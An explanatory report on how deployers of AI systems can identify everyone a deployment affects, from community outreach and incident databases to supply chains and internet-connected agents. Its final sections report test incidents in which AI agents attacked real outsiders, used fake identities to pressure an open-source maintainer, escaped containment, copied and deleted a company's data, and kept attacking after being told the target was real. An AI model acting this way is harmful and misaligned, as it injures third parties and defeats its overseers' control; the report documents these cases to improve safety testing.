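The deployer has to talk to outsiders to learn what its staff do not know. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has developed a way for public agencies to do this through organisations that residents already belong to or rely on.

Under the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, an official first names the system and the groups with little part in the agency's technology decisions, such as refugees or frontline workers. The official then searches for reports that the technique behind the system (such as risk scoring) is less accurate for some demographic groups, and asks which local people would suffer if the fault remained. The official adds any other group that matters locally, chooses at least three groups, and looks for community organisations, unions or advocacy groups that represent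 them. Ideal partners have direct contact with their members, full-time staff and an interest in policy. Before writing to an organisation, the official checks whether a colleague already knows someone there.

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, describes how to run the meetings. Each group has two sessions, the first an introduction to AI and the second a discussion of the system and people's hopes and fears about it. The agency needs an accessible room, interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the partner organisation. Three groups would mean six sessions of up to 90 minutes, plus weeks of preparation, which makes this by far the most demanding of the methods. The toolkit recommends holding the sessions as early as possible, ideally while the agency is still deciding what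 problem to solve.

The lab tried its approach in San José, San Francisco and South Africa, on systems for city government, commercial wellness and support for victims of gender-based violence. Participants without technical expertise raised concerns about the criminalisation of homelessness, the retraumatisation of survivors and dependence on wellness chatbots. Data & Society concludes that technical audits alone would have missed these risks, which is plausible because even an accurate system could cause all three. Data & Society also found that consultation may become symbolic if nobody has committed to act on the results.

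The outreach plan could leave some affected parties off the list. It has the city search for groups for whom a system may be inaccurate, which would not turn up landlords or new applicants, whom even a perfectly accurate score could harm. The plan could also miss groups that have no organisation to contact.

Referrals can partly make up for this. Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Cross-cutting*, guidance from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, recommend "snowballing", which means asking each person or group who else the assessor should consult. They consider it particularly useful for reaching marginalised people. A tenants' association might mention lodgers who pay in cash and suggest a food bank that knows people who are afraid to claim. Each extra question takes almost no time once a meeting is under way.

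Müller and colleagues observe that interviews with known stakeholders may not reveal the indirect ones. People tend to recommend others they know, so the city should start with several organizations that have little contact with each other, such as the caseworkers' union, a landlords' federation and a food bank.

Claimants may also be afraid to speak to the office that can stop their payments. Where direct contact is risky or impossible, Kernell and Veiberg suggest that an assessor can use a proxy, someone who knows a group's experiences without belonging to it. The assessor should check how much of the group the proxy is in contact with, because an organisation that speaks for a whole community may draw nearly all its members from one part of it.

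### Past incidents

Records of earlier failures show who got hurt in similar deployments. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab gives the example of a health insurance algorithm that used past spending to measure medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients, who were sicker than white patients at the same level of spending. The city's old case files could skew its system's scores in a similar way, because they record where investigators looked as well as where they found fraud. Districts with many past checks may get higher scores for that reason alone, so their residents belong on the list.

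It is hard to know which past incidents are relevant to a new product. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for finding them. The team collected 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public database, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt. The language model GPT-4o described every incident and product using the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of application and the target users. A ranking model then suggested the five most relevant incidents for each product. For a digital wallet, one suggestion was an incident that a search for wallets alone would have missed, in which a fault at the chatbot company Character AI let users see other people's private conversations.

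GPT-4o also acted as the judge, and chose the tool's suggestions over those from a simple comparison of texts in 86.2% of 246 pairs. Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people familiar with AI to plan a risk assessment before and after using the tool. The participants rated their later plans higher on all 11 scales, but there was no control group, so some of the improvement might have come from simply planning a second time.

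The participants' requests are more relevant to building a list than these scores. The eight features covered a product's target users but no one else it might affect. Participants wanted the tool to cover other affected groups too, such as children, older people and marginalised communities. They also asked for information about where data come from, who can see them and how harm spreads. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response, one of them for vulnerable groups. GPT-4o rated the new version above the text comparison in 91.4% of pairs, up from 86.2%, but the rise is hard to interpret because the criteria had changed to draw on the participants' comments. Neither percentage measures whether anyone found a group they would otherwise have missed.

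A search of a public database takes an afternoon. Its main limitation is that databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and reported. People who quietly give up a benefit they are entitled to are unlikely to appear in them.

### Asking a language model

A language model can produce a list in seconds. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) used GPT-4 to do this as the first stage of a method for anticipating harm. They gave it an example that listed nine stakeholders of a bank's system for judging loan applications. They then asked for the active and passive stakeholders of a system that had replaced a company's HR manager and screens its job candidates. Active stakeholders shape the system, while passive stakeholders are affected by it but do not shape it.

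GPT-4 proposed 13 stakeholders, six active and seven passive. The passive ones were applicants, applicants from marginalised groups, their families, existing employees, other companies, unions and advocacy groups, and society at large. The list is a decent start and includes families and existing employees, who are easy to overlook. But six of the seven passive stakeholders closely match ones in the loan example (e.g. "other banks" became "other companies"), so GPT-4 may have relied more on the example than on the details of the hiring case. It also left out the HR manager who had lost a job to the system, whom the prompt mentioned. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably do better.

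Tantalaki and colleagues then cut their list for the hiring system to four stakeholders (the applicant, marginalised applicant groups, the developer and the company) to make their survey clear and manageable. They also kept only four for a second system, which diagnoses disease. They combined these eight stakeholders with five kinds of bias to produce 40 short scenarios. Each of 251 students judged two scenarios, choosing up to two likely harms, and GPT-4 judged all 40. In the scenario where a hiring system had learned from unrepresentative data, for example, 11 of 19 answers named lost opportunities as a harm to the applicant. Neither the students nor GPT-4 judged the harm to applicants' families or existing employees, because those groups were no longer on the list.

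Four was a reasonable number for a survey, but a deployer that shortened its list in the same way would leave most of the passive stakeholders out of its assessment. A fixed quota can also leave people out. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) asked GPT-4o for three users, three groups of affected people and three secondary groups for each of three systems, including one that blocks bank customers' transactions that it flags as possible fraud. The quota ensures some attention to people further from the system, but it excludes any tenth group, however badly the system affects it.

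Zhou and colleagues avoid a quota by automating the snowball method. Their tool starts with a set of roles, such as developer, end user and regulator. For each role, a language model names others whom the system significantly affects or who have influence over it. The tool merges roles with similar descriptions and repeats the process until no new ones appear or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Simulated stakeholders then suggest risks to one another, and the tool prioritizes risks from roles that link otherwise separate groups.

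They compared the tool's results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had written in workshops, and with those from simpler uses of language models. For a companion chatbot, the tool's risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and were no less plausible or severe. In a second trial, 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries worked in 11 teams, some starting from the practitioners' risks and others from the tool's. The teams with the tool's list identified more risks, especially systemic ones.

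These results suggest that the automated snowball finds more than a single prompt does, but they concern lists of risks, and a team could think of more risks without thinking of more people. None of these projects compared whom a model and a group of affected people would name for the same deployment. Such a test would cost little. The merging step also needs care, because the tool might treat "migrant women" as a duplicate of "women".

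Asking a model costs almost nothing, and its suggestions are most useful as questions for people who know the place. A model can't account for the fact that the city's investigators question neighbours unless someone includes that in the prompt. Every team in the second trial began with a list, so the trial can't show whether starting with one is better than starting with a blank page. Until someone tests this, a deployer should ask people for their own suggestions before showing them the model's.

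### The city's candidate list

In the invented example, the city first traces its routes, then adds to them using the other methods. The last column below illustrates how each method might contribute, and is not evidence of how well the method works.

| Candidate | Route | How the city found them |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the 60,000 households | Benefit records → score → possible check and suspended payment | Tracing |
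| Claimants whose hours change weekly | Varying wage reports → high score → repeated checks | Legal advice centre |
| Claimants who speak little of the official language | Letter asking for documents → missed deadline → suspended payment | Community session |
| Children in scored households | Suspended payment → less money at home | Checklist |
| Lodgers and relatives in the home | Water reading → high score → home visit | Tenants' association |
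| Households the city underpays | Check → discovery of the error → higher payment | Staff workshop |
| People investigated in the past five years | Old case files → training data | Tracing |
| Residents of districts with many past checks | Old case files → higher scores → more visits | Incident search |
| Residents who claim nothing | Water readings for every home → city database | Tracing |
| Hotline callers and the people they accuse | Call record → score → investigator's questions | Tracing |
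| Neighbours of households under investigation | Home visit → questions | Checklist |
| New applicants | Staff time spent on scores → later first payment | Staff workshop |
| People who are entitled to a benefit but do not claim | News of the checks → fear → no claim | Food bank, on the tenants' association's advice |
| Friends and relatives who lend money | Suspended payment → request for a loan | Language model |
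| Private landlords and housing associations | Suspended payment → late rent | Tracing |
| Employers | Disputed wage report → request for records | Language model |
| Advice centres and food banks | Suspended payments → more clients | Community session |
| Caseworkers and investigators | Scores → changed workload and less discretion | Checklist |
| A debt collection agency and the people it pursues | Finding of overpayment → order to recover it | Tracing |
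| People whom staff know privately | Improper search → loss of privacy | List of misuses |
| Families in contact with other departments | Score passed on → suspicion in an unrelated case | List of misuses |
| The provider and its staff | Contract → income and support work | Checklist |
| Neighbours of the data centre | Computing → demand for power and water, noise | Tracing |
| Other taxpayers | Recovered money → city budget | Language model |

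One person can appear in several rows. A lodger who speaks little of the official language may find it hard to answer an investigator's questions, and the city would not see that from either row alone. Councillors and regulators with power over the system are left out because they belong on the separate list of people with authority.

All 24 entries are candidates, and some of the routes may turn out to be wrong. The city can test many of them with a factual question, such as whether tenants fall behind on rent during a six-week suspension. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) advises designers to identify the most consequential indirect stakeholders early, which is hard to do without a long list to choose from. The new applicants made the list only because of a remark in a staff workshop, yet an applicant who waits an extra month for a first payment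 may be worse off than a claimant who receives a single visit.

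## People affected without using the system

Apart from the caseworkers and investigators, hardly anyone on the city's candidate list would ever log in to its scoring system. The city found some of these non-users only by chance. An assessor can find them more reliably by checking each route through which a deployment can affect a non-user. One person may appear under several of the seven routes below.

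| Route | Question for the assessor | Record that would reveal the people |
|---|---|---|
| Being scored | About whom does the system produce a score, alert or decision? | Output logs, including low scores and alerts that staff dismissed |
| Having data processed | Whose data does the system collect, store or learn from? | The inventory of data sources, with a sample of real records |
| Standing near a machine | Who could be in its path, or near the people it summons? | Route maps, visitor counts, near-miss reports |
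| Depending on a decision subject | Who loses money, care or a home if this person is refused? | Household members, carers and guarantors named in case files |
| Being treated as a member of an inferred group | Which traits lead the system to treat people alike, and who shares them? | The list of inputs, and results broken down by district, language or age |
| Having a relationship changed by someone else's use | Whom might users treat differently? | Complaints and grievances, interviews with relatives and colleagues |
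| Losing work or income | Who did this work before, or earned money from the people who will now use the system? | Staffing plans, cancelled contracts, sales and web traffic figures |

### Cases along each route

In 2025 a weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity of the outcome on the surrounding procedure, which didn't require anyone to confirm the alert before the police responded. Such a detector also analyses images of students it doesn't flag. A log of alerts would omit these students, so an assessor should ask whose images the system analyses as well as whose set off an alarm.

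Other people never receive a score, but the system holds data about them. In October 2025 the privacy organisation Noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI, whose facial recognition system relies on images the company gathered without authorisation. In *Clearview AI Faces Criminal Complaint in Europe for Illegal Facial Recognition Practices* (2025), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, treats the violation of privacy and data protection rights as a harm in itself. A police force that used such a system would have to count everyone whose face is in the database as affected, although it would never look for most of them.

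Smart glasses and transcription tools raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A clinic's inventory might describe its transcription data as "audio of appointments", which suggests that the data involves only doctors and patients. Someone who listened to ten recordings would probably also hear a daughter interpreting for her mother, or a patient talking about a neighbour.

For people near a machine, it helps to consider each malfunction separately, because different malfunctions can endanger different people. The OECD monitor describes a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless car without a steering wheel or pedals, that ran red lights and braked for obstacles that did not exist. Running a red light endangers people crossing the road, while sudden braking endangers drivers behind the car. Neighbours of a data centre also live near a machine, but environmental law has its own tests for them.

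The clearest case of harm to people who depend on a decision subject comes from the Netherlands, where a system wrongly identified thousands of families as childcare benefits fraudsters. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) counts both the money these households lost and their unequal treatment as harms. Each accusation concerned a benefits claim, but the whole household had to live on less. Reports of a refusal usually focus on the person refused, so an assessor has to look in the case file for a partner, a child or a guarantor.

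People can also suffer because a system has placed them in a group. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which AI systems misread the emotions of entire demographic groups. Recruiters and schools, among others, use emotion recognition. An applicant may get a poor interview score because the software misreads people from that applicant's background as angry, even if nobody recorded the background.

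This route is hard to see in reports of single events, because the pattern appears only when someone compares many people. Jiao and colleagues examined 1,331 incidents involving children and coded each one for its main harm to the wider population. Only nine were coded as discrimination, stereotyping, stigmatisation or marginalisation of a group. A deployer therefore needs to break down its own results by trait and by combinations of traits. In *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) use 5,300 incident reports to argue for examining combinations.

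An AI system can change a relationship even when neither person in it uses the system. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes scammers who used AI-made images to convince a French woman that she was in a relationship with the actor Brad Pitt. Over 18 months she reportedly divorced her husband and sent the scammers $850,000. The company that made the image tool would have no record of her husband.

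Finally, a deployment can take away someone's income by changing what other people do. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Google could have found the outlets in its own traffic figures, but finding the journalists and freelancers who depend on those outlets would have taken another step.

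An AI system can also harm people who work in the same trade as its users but don't use AI themselves. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, report that several magazines closed their online portals because they received so many poor AI-written submissions. Writers who had never used AI also lost a place to send their work.

### Who is harmed, according to incident databases

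Several teams have counted the victims in public databases of AI incidents, and their results seem to conflict. Vei and colleagues found that users and vulnerable groups suffered harm most often, while Li and colleagues found that most incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams chose and labelled incidents.

*AI Harmonics* is a method for ranking kinds of harm. Vei and colleagues tested it on 816 annotations that experts made in spring 2024 for the incident database AIAAIC. The annotators assigned the victims to nine groups. Under human rights and civil liberties, for example, they marked vulnerable groups 40 times and users 39 times. Under physical harm, they marked vulnerable groups 22 times and users 14 times. They marked "subjects" rarely or never in almost every category.

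The definitions explain much of this. A subject is someone "targeted by a technology system over which they have little or no control", such as a patient, student or immigrant. But users include job and visa applicants who consciously interact with a system. An applicant rejected by a government's software could fit either definition, depending on whether the annotator thinks the applicant knew they were interacting with it. The totals do not show how many "users" were applicants and how many were ordinary customers.

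The label "vulnerable groups" causes a different problem because it describes who people are, such as children or disabled people, and not how the system came to affect them. A child harmed by a chatbot and a child harmed by a parent's loss of benefits both count as vulnerable, though only the first used an AI system. The figures are also counts of annotations, and more than one expert could annotate an incident, so some incidents may weigh more than others.

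These choices affect the ranking. The method ranks the groups by how severe harm to each would be, then gives each kind of harm a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when more of the harm falls on groups near the top of the ranking. The score is the area under a curve that plots each group's rank, divided by the number of groups, against the cumulative share of harm.

Suppose three groups are ranked from the general public (lowest) through users to vulnerable groups (highest), and they suffer 20%, 30% and 50% of the harm respectively. If straight lines join the points, the score is (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 2.5) ÷ 3 = 0.6. Relabelling half of the vulnerable people as users would lower the score to about 0.52, although nobody's situation would have changed.

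Vei and colleagues report that the ranking of harms shifted only modestly when they removed up to 80% of the annotations at random. This suggests that the sample was large enough, but the test can't detect a label that annotators consistently applied in a questionable way. If they consistently labeled applicants as users, a random fifth of the data would contain the same mistake.

Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which both draw mainly on news reports. They included only incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. People counted as "interacting" if they used the system directly and intentionally, or had developed or deployed it. Everyone else was "non-interacting", including communities and society as a whole.

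Two features of the study make it more likely to record harm to non-users. First, malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, and when someone uses a tool to defraud or humiliate another person, the victim is almost by definition not the user. People whose faces appear in fake images are a large part of this group. Second, if an incident involved more than two harms, the coders kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by how many people were affected. A harm to society could therefore replace a harm to one user in the data.

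Li and colleagues contrast their result with a 2024 study by Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues, which used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to real differences between generative and older AI. This is probably partly right, since deepfake fraud has few equivalents among older systems. But differences in how the two studies classified incidents could produce a gap in the same direction, and nobody seems to have applied both classification schemes to the same incidents.

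Richards and colleagues applied a third scheme to 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They found harm to the public in 39%, to users in 35% and to vulnerable individuals in 34%. The groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added to get a total for non-users. "Public" covers people harmed in ordinary civic life, for example while crossing a border or visiting a hospital. A separate group, "participants", covers people who encounter AI because they are seeking something else, such as a job.

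The table applies the three schemes to the same people. Its last column assumes that the system is generative, because Li and colleagues studied only generative systems.

| Person | Vei and colleagues | Richards and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver whose car's autopilot crashes | User | User | End user |
| Job applicant whom an employer's system ranks | User, if aware of the system | Participant | Individual beyond the end user |
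| Visa applicant whom a government's system assesses | User, if aware of the system | Public | Individual beyond the end user |
| Student whom a weapons detector flags | Subject, vulnerable group or both | Public and vulnerable individual | Individual beyond the end user |
| Pedestrian whom a driverless car hits | General public | Public | Individual beyond the end user |

When deciding who is affected, the applicants are better described as non-users, because they may fill in a form but do not operate the system that assesses it. If they are classed as non-users, the prominence of users in *AI Harmonics* is weak evidence that a deployer can focus on its users.

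Larger datasets do not show how many of the people harmed were non-users. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents to compare with company disclosures. They recorded whether each incident harmed an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, but not whether the victim was a user. Jiao and colleagues observe that the harmed child is often not the account holder, but they do not count these cases because their coding scheme has no category for them.

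The OECD monitor has a field for affected stakeholders. Its entry on the Cybercab lists only "Consumers", although a car that runs a red light also endangers people who are not customers. An OECD entry from February 2026, on fake health advertisements in Brazil, also lists only consumers and omits the doctors and celebrities whose likenesses the advertisers used. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models have classified the monitor's events since November 2024, which may explain why the labels include only the most obvious victims.

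The mix of incidents also changes over time. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that deepfake scams and delusions brought on by chatbots have both risen steadily. More scams would raise the share of victims who are non-users, and more delusions would lower it. Editors also affect the mix. Richards and colleagues found that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound.

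An assessor can therefore use these databases to find out how people get hurt, but not to estimate what fraction of a deployment's victims will be non-users. The databases would be more useful if they separately recorded whether each person harmed operated the system, whether it produced an output about them, and which social groups they belong to.

### Emotional harm to people around the user

The databases are least likely to show harms that build up slowly between people. Ifländer and colleagues argue that AI systems can harm people close to a user by changing how the user feels and behaves. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister to a chatbot that habitually agrees with him. He becomes surer that he was right, so he doesn't call her to make up. His sister is worse off, although she has never used the chatbot and may not know that he does.

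They also suggest that someone who gets used to chatbots, which are patient and have no needs of their own, may gradually come to find friends and partners tiring by comparison. The user might then put less effort into those relationships, which would leave the friends and partners worse off too.

The evidence is better for the effect on the user than for the effect on the other person. Ifländer and colleagues present a conceptual argument, not an experiment of their own. For the quarrel, they rely on Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people who interacted with sycophantic systems felt more strongly that they were right and were less willing to resolve conflicts. Willingness is reasonable to measure, but it is not the same as what people later do, and it is not a direct measure of how the other person fares.

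They also cite an analysis of more than 391,000 conversations in which chatbots were sycophantic in over 70% of messages. The users had all experienced negative outcomes, so the figure can't be applied to users in general. For the slower process, they offer a plausible mechanism but no measurements of friends or partners. The Brad Pitt scam doesn't fill this gap because the damage came from deliberate deception.

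It is also unclear when a changed relationship counts as a harm. If a chatbot encourages someone to stop giving in to a bullying partner, the partner is worse off but has no more reason to complain than a café owner who loses customers to a better café. An assessor should record such effects and then ask whether the other person has lost something they could reasonably expect, such as a fair hearing.

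This evidence is enough to justify listing partners, relatives and colleagues as affected by a companion chatbot, but too weak to estimate how many of them will suffer. Likewise, if a company gives its managers a chatbot for advice on disputes with staff, the employees in those disputes belong on the list, and the company can track whether the number of formal grievances changes. A better test would randomly assign people to a more or a less agreeable chatbot, and question them and someone close to them before and after.

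### People who leave no trace in the system

Some affected people appear in neither the deployer's records nor the databases. People who decide not to apply, such as residents put off by the city's fraud checks, are the hardest to find because they never submit an application that would record them.

The city should ask who would have applied without the system. It could compare the number of claims before and after it announced the system, preferably alongside a similar city that changed nothing. It could also count online forms that people start but abandon, and compare the number of claimants with an estimate of how many residents are eligible.

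None of these figures is conclusive. Claims may fall because more people have found work, or because the system has put off dishonest claimants, as the city intended. Conversations at food banks and advice centres can help to tell these explanations apart. Even if a rumour, rather than the system itself, keeps people away, their loss is an effect of the deployment if the rumour would not exist without it. The city may be able to prevent that loss with a clear letter.

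People whom a system fails to detect are sometimes easier to find. Richards and colleagues mention an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. Patients whose sepsis such a tool misses still have scores on file, though no alerts, so the hospital can identify them afterwards by comparing all scores with later diagnoses. But if a driverless car never detects a pedestrian, its log may contain nothing about that person, and the deployer would need reports from the police, ambulance crews or witnesses.

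Whether a patient whose sepsis the system missed counts as affected depends on what the system is compared with. If nurses used to check everyone and now wait for alerts, the patient is worse off than without the system. If nobody would have noticed the sepsis anyway, the system has failed to help but has not made matters worse. The patient still belongs on the list of affected people while the hospital is choosing an alert threshold, because a more sensitive setting might have caught the sepsis.

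Future applicants are easier to anticipate, but the city cannot yet identify them individually. It plans to run its system for two years, and a household that first claims a benefit in the twentieth month is not in today's data. The city can still list "people who will apply during the deployment" as a category and use past applications to judge who they are likely to be. It should also consider how they might differ from past applicants. If a large factory is about to close, for example, many of the new claimants will have steady work histories and no experience of the benefits office, unlike the people in the old case files.

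Some people will apply only after the two years are over. If the city trains its next system on decisions made with this one, an error made now could affect them too, so the city should record who will be able to reuse the data and for how long. It can't notify these people yet, but it can put a notice on the form they will fill in.

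## Organisations and AI agents further down the line

The city in the benefits example runs its own scoring system, so it can ask its caseworkers what happened after a high score. Many deployers can't do this, because they pass the output to another organisation and don't see the decision it makes. The assessor has to find out whom the organisations and AI agents further down the line affect.

### One chain, link by link

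Suppose a technology company supplies a language model. A software firm uses it to build a product that reads the bank statements of people looking for a flat and grades each person from A to E. A tenant-screening agency uses the product and sells the graded reports to landlords. One landlord buys a report on a nurse whose sister sends her money every month. The model mistakes the gifts for loans, so the nurse gets a D, and the landlord lets the flat to someone else.

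| Link | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Technology company (model provider) | How many requests the software firm sends, and their text if the contract allows | What anyone does with the grades |
| Software firm (application builder) | Its own instructions to the model, test results, complaints from agencies | What an update changed inside the model, and which applicants landlords refuse |
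| Screening agency (deployer) | The nurse's bank statements and her grade | That the money was a gift, and whether she got the flat |
| Landlord (customer) | The grade and the other applicants | The bank statements and the mistake |
| Nurse (person finally affected) | The refusal, and the truth about the money | The grade and the companies behind it |

Nobody in this chain can see the whole mistake. The nurse knows that the money was a gift, and the landlord knows that the D was the reason for the rejection, but they have no reason to discuss it. The agency would list applicants as affected because it holds their data, but it doesn't know how often someone loses a home because of a D. It could estimate this by asking a sample of landlords what they did with last month's reports, and a sample of applicants whether the reports were accurate.

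The law can make a chain easier to see. In the United States, a landlord who refuses someone partly because of a screening report must name the agency that supplied it. The nurse could then dispute the report with the agency, though she still wouldn't know about the software firm or the technology company.

### Recourse and repair

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analyses what the parties in such a chain can do about a harm. Recourse is a step by either the responsible party or the harmed party that stops the harm. Repair corrects the harm, to return the harmed party to their earlier position. Reparation is compensation, and prevention means acting before any harm occurs. A remedy has to be physically, technically and legally possible, and the parties who must carry it out have to agree to it or face enough pressure to accept it.

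In the nurse's case, the agency could withdraw its grades until someone fixes the fault, but that would help the next applicant more than it would help her. The agency could also correct her record in a day, but it could not get the flat back for her, because someone else now lives there. An assessor should therefore note, for each affected party, which link in the chain could stop the harm and whether anyone could still undo it by the time it came to light.

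Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company updates the software that turns doctors' dictation into notes. The new version is better overall but worse at recognising a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. A records platform passes the notes to another company's model, which estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. The estimates become less accurate in some hospitals, doctors respond less to patients at high risk, and several hospitals drop the sepsis product.

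The sepsis company has lost income because of a change it never saw, and the speech company may not know this. If the speech company listed only doctors and patients as affected parties, it would leave out a business with a strong interest in hearing about updates. There are real precedents outside AI, such as the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, mentioned by Hopkins and colleagues, that grounded millions of air travellers in July 2024. Few of those travellers had probably thought CrowdStrike affected them before then.

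The remedies depend on who owns the links in the chain. If many small companies compete, a hospital can easily switch to another sepsis product, but patients will be no safer if the new one relies on the same faulty notes. A single company that owns the whole chain can trace the fault more easily, but will fix it according to its own priorities. If one company owns all the models and the records platform is independent, the platform's operator can see both the model updates and their effects in the hospital. An assessor who can't trace a chain's effects should look for a company in that position and ask it what happens further down.

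This analysis is conceptual, with no interviews or fieldwork, so it can't show how often remedies fail in practice. It also puts hospitals and patients in one stakeholder group, which is too coarse for a list of affected people. A hospital can cancel a contract or ask for a discount, but a patient with untreated sepsis can do neither and has to discover the error before suing anyone.

### Agents on the open internet

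In the examples so far, most people and organisations in the chain have a contract with the next one. An AI agent with internet access can affect people who have no contract with anybody in the chain. The landlord might use an agent to let the flat and arrange repairs. It collects asking rents from 40 property websites, whose operators pay to serve the pages. It asks 12 plumbers to quote for fixing one leaking tap, and 11 of them spend part of an evening on quotes for a job they won't get. When it finds a fault in free booking software, it sends a proposed fix to the volunteer maintainer, who then has to check it.

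None of these people agreed to take part. Each loses only a little time or money, but the requests take the landlord almost no effort, so the agent may make far more of them than a person would. If 5,000 landlords use the same agent, plumbers could spend much of their week on quotes that don't lead to work. No single landlord would notice this, so the agent's provider is better placed to assess it.

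With an AI agent, starting from what it has permission to do works better than tracing routes one step at a time, because nobody knows in advance which steps it will take. The list should include the people who receive its messages if it can send them, sellers if it can buy things, and the people who review and use its code if it can submit any.

### The AI Security Institute's test

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, showed the need for such a list. AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks, with internet access and with some safeguards turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The report counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the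 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve it.

The agents also reached other users of GitHub, which hosts the project, and a member of the public who suspected that some code was malicious and examined it safely. Some attempts targeted other people's AI coding tools. If the maintainer had approved the code, the project's users would also have been at risk.

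AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. The maintainer was still affected, because dealing with a deceptive campaign takes time and gives a person reason to worry, even if the campaign fails. AISI worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had interacted with, and contacted other affected parties itself.

A test like this is also a deployment, but a list of who is affected by a test would normally include the staff who run it and the companies that supply the models, and perhaps nobody else. The official forms would not have corrected this, because they are mainly for systems in ordinary use. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts most testing done before a system reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions.

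A test meant to be sealed off can still affect outsiders. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, a model attacked a real company whose only connection with the test was that it shared a name with the fictional target. The model copied the company's user data in bulk and deleted records.

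In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares several incidents. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose. Martin considers the lack of monitoring the common failure. The incidents also show that, when scoping, testers should list the outsiders an agent could reach if containment failed and decide beforehand how to notify them.

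Giving the model that list is not enough to protect the people on it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran part of the incident in simulation and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

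Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. The low rates are hard to interpret because newer Anthropic models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment, and GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping.

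Limits on access are more dependable than instructions. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI simulated every action for *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), so the model could not reach any outsider. Products can have limits too. If the landlord's agent can write only to applicants and three plumbers who have agreed to receive requests, the list of affected people is short and fairly reliable.

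### Developers' rules on third parties

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people who are not giving them instructions. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models take increasingly consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Under the new version, a model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and attend to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Those people would seem to include the 11 disappointed plumbers.

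Two details of OpenAI's updated Model Spec affect how much protection outsiders get. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a rule that a model should treat its side effects as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This rule addresses the reasoning of Mythos 5, which often described the real maintainer as part of the exercise. However, OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from the level that only OpenAI can set to one that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports a view that it makes no practical difference. Letting users override a protection for outsiders is at least odd, because the user is the person who benefits from the agent's work.

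The revised Spec also has a note against bypassing a restriction through delegation or indirect action. Without it, a model in a chain of agents could hand a forbidden step to another model.

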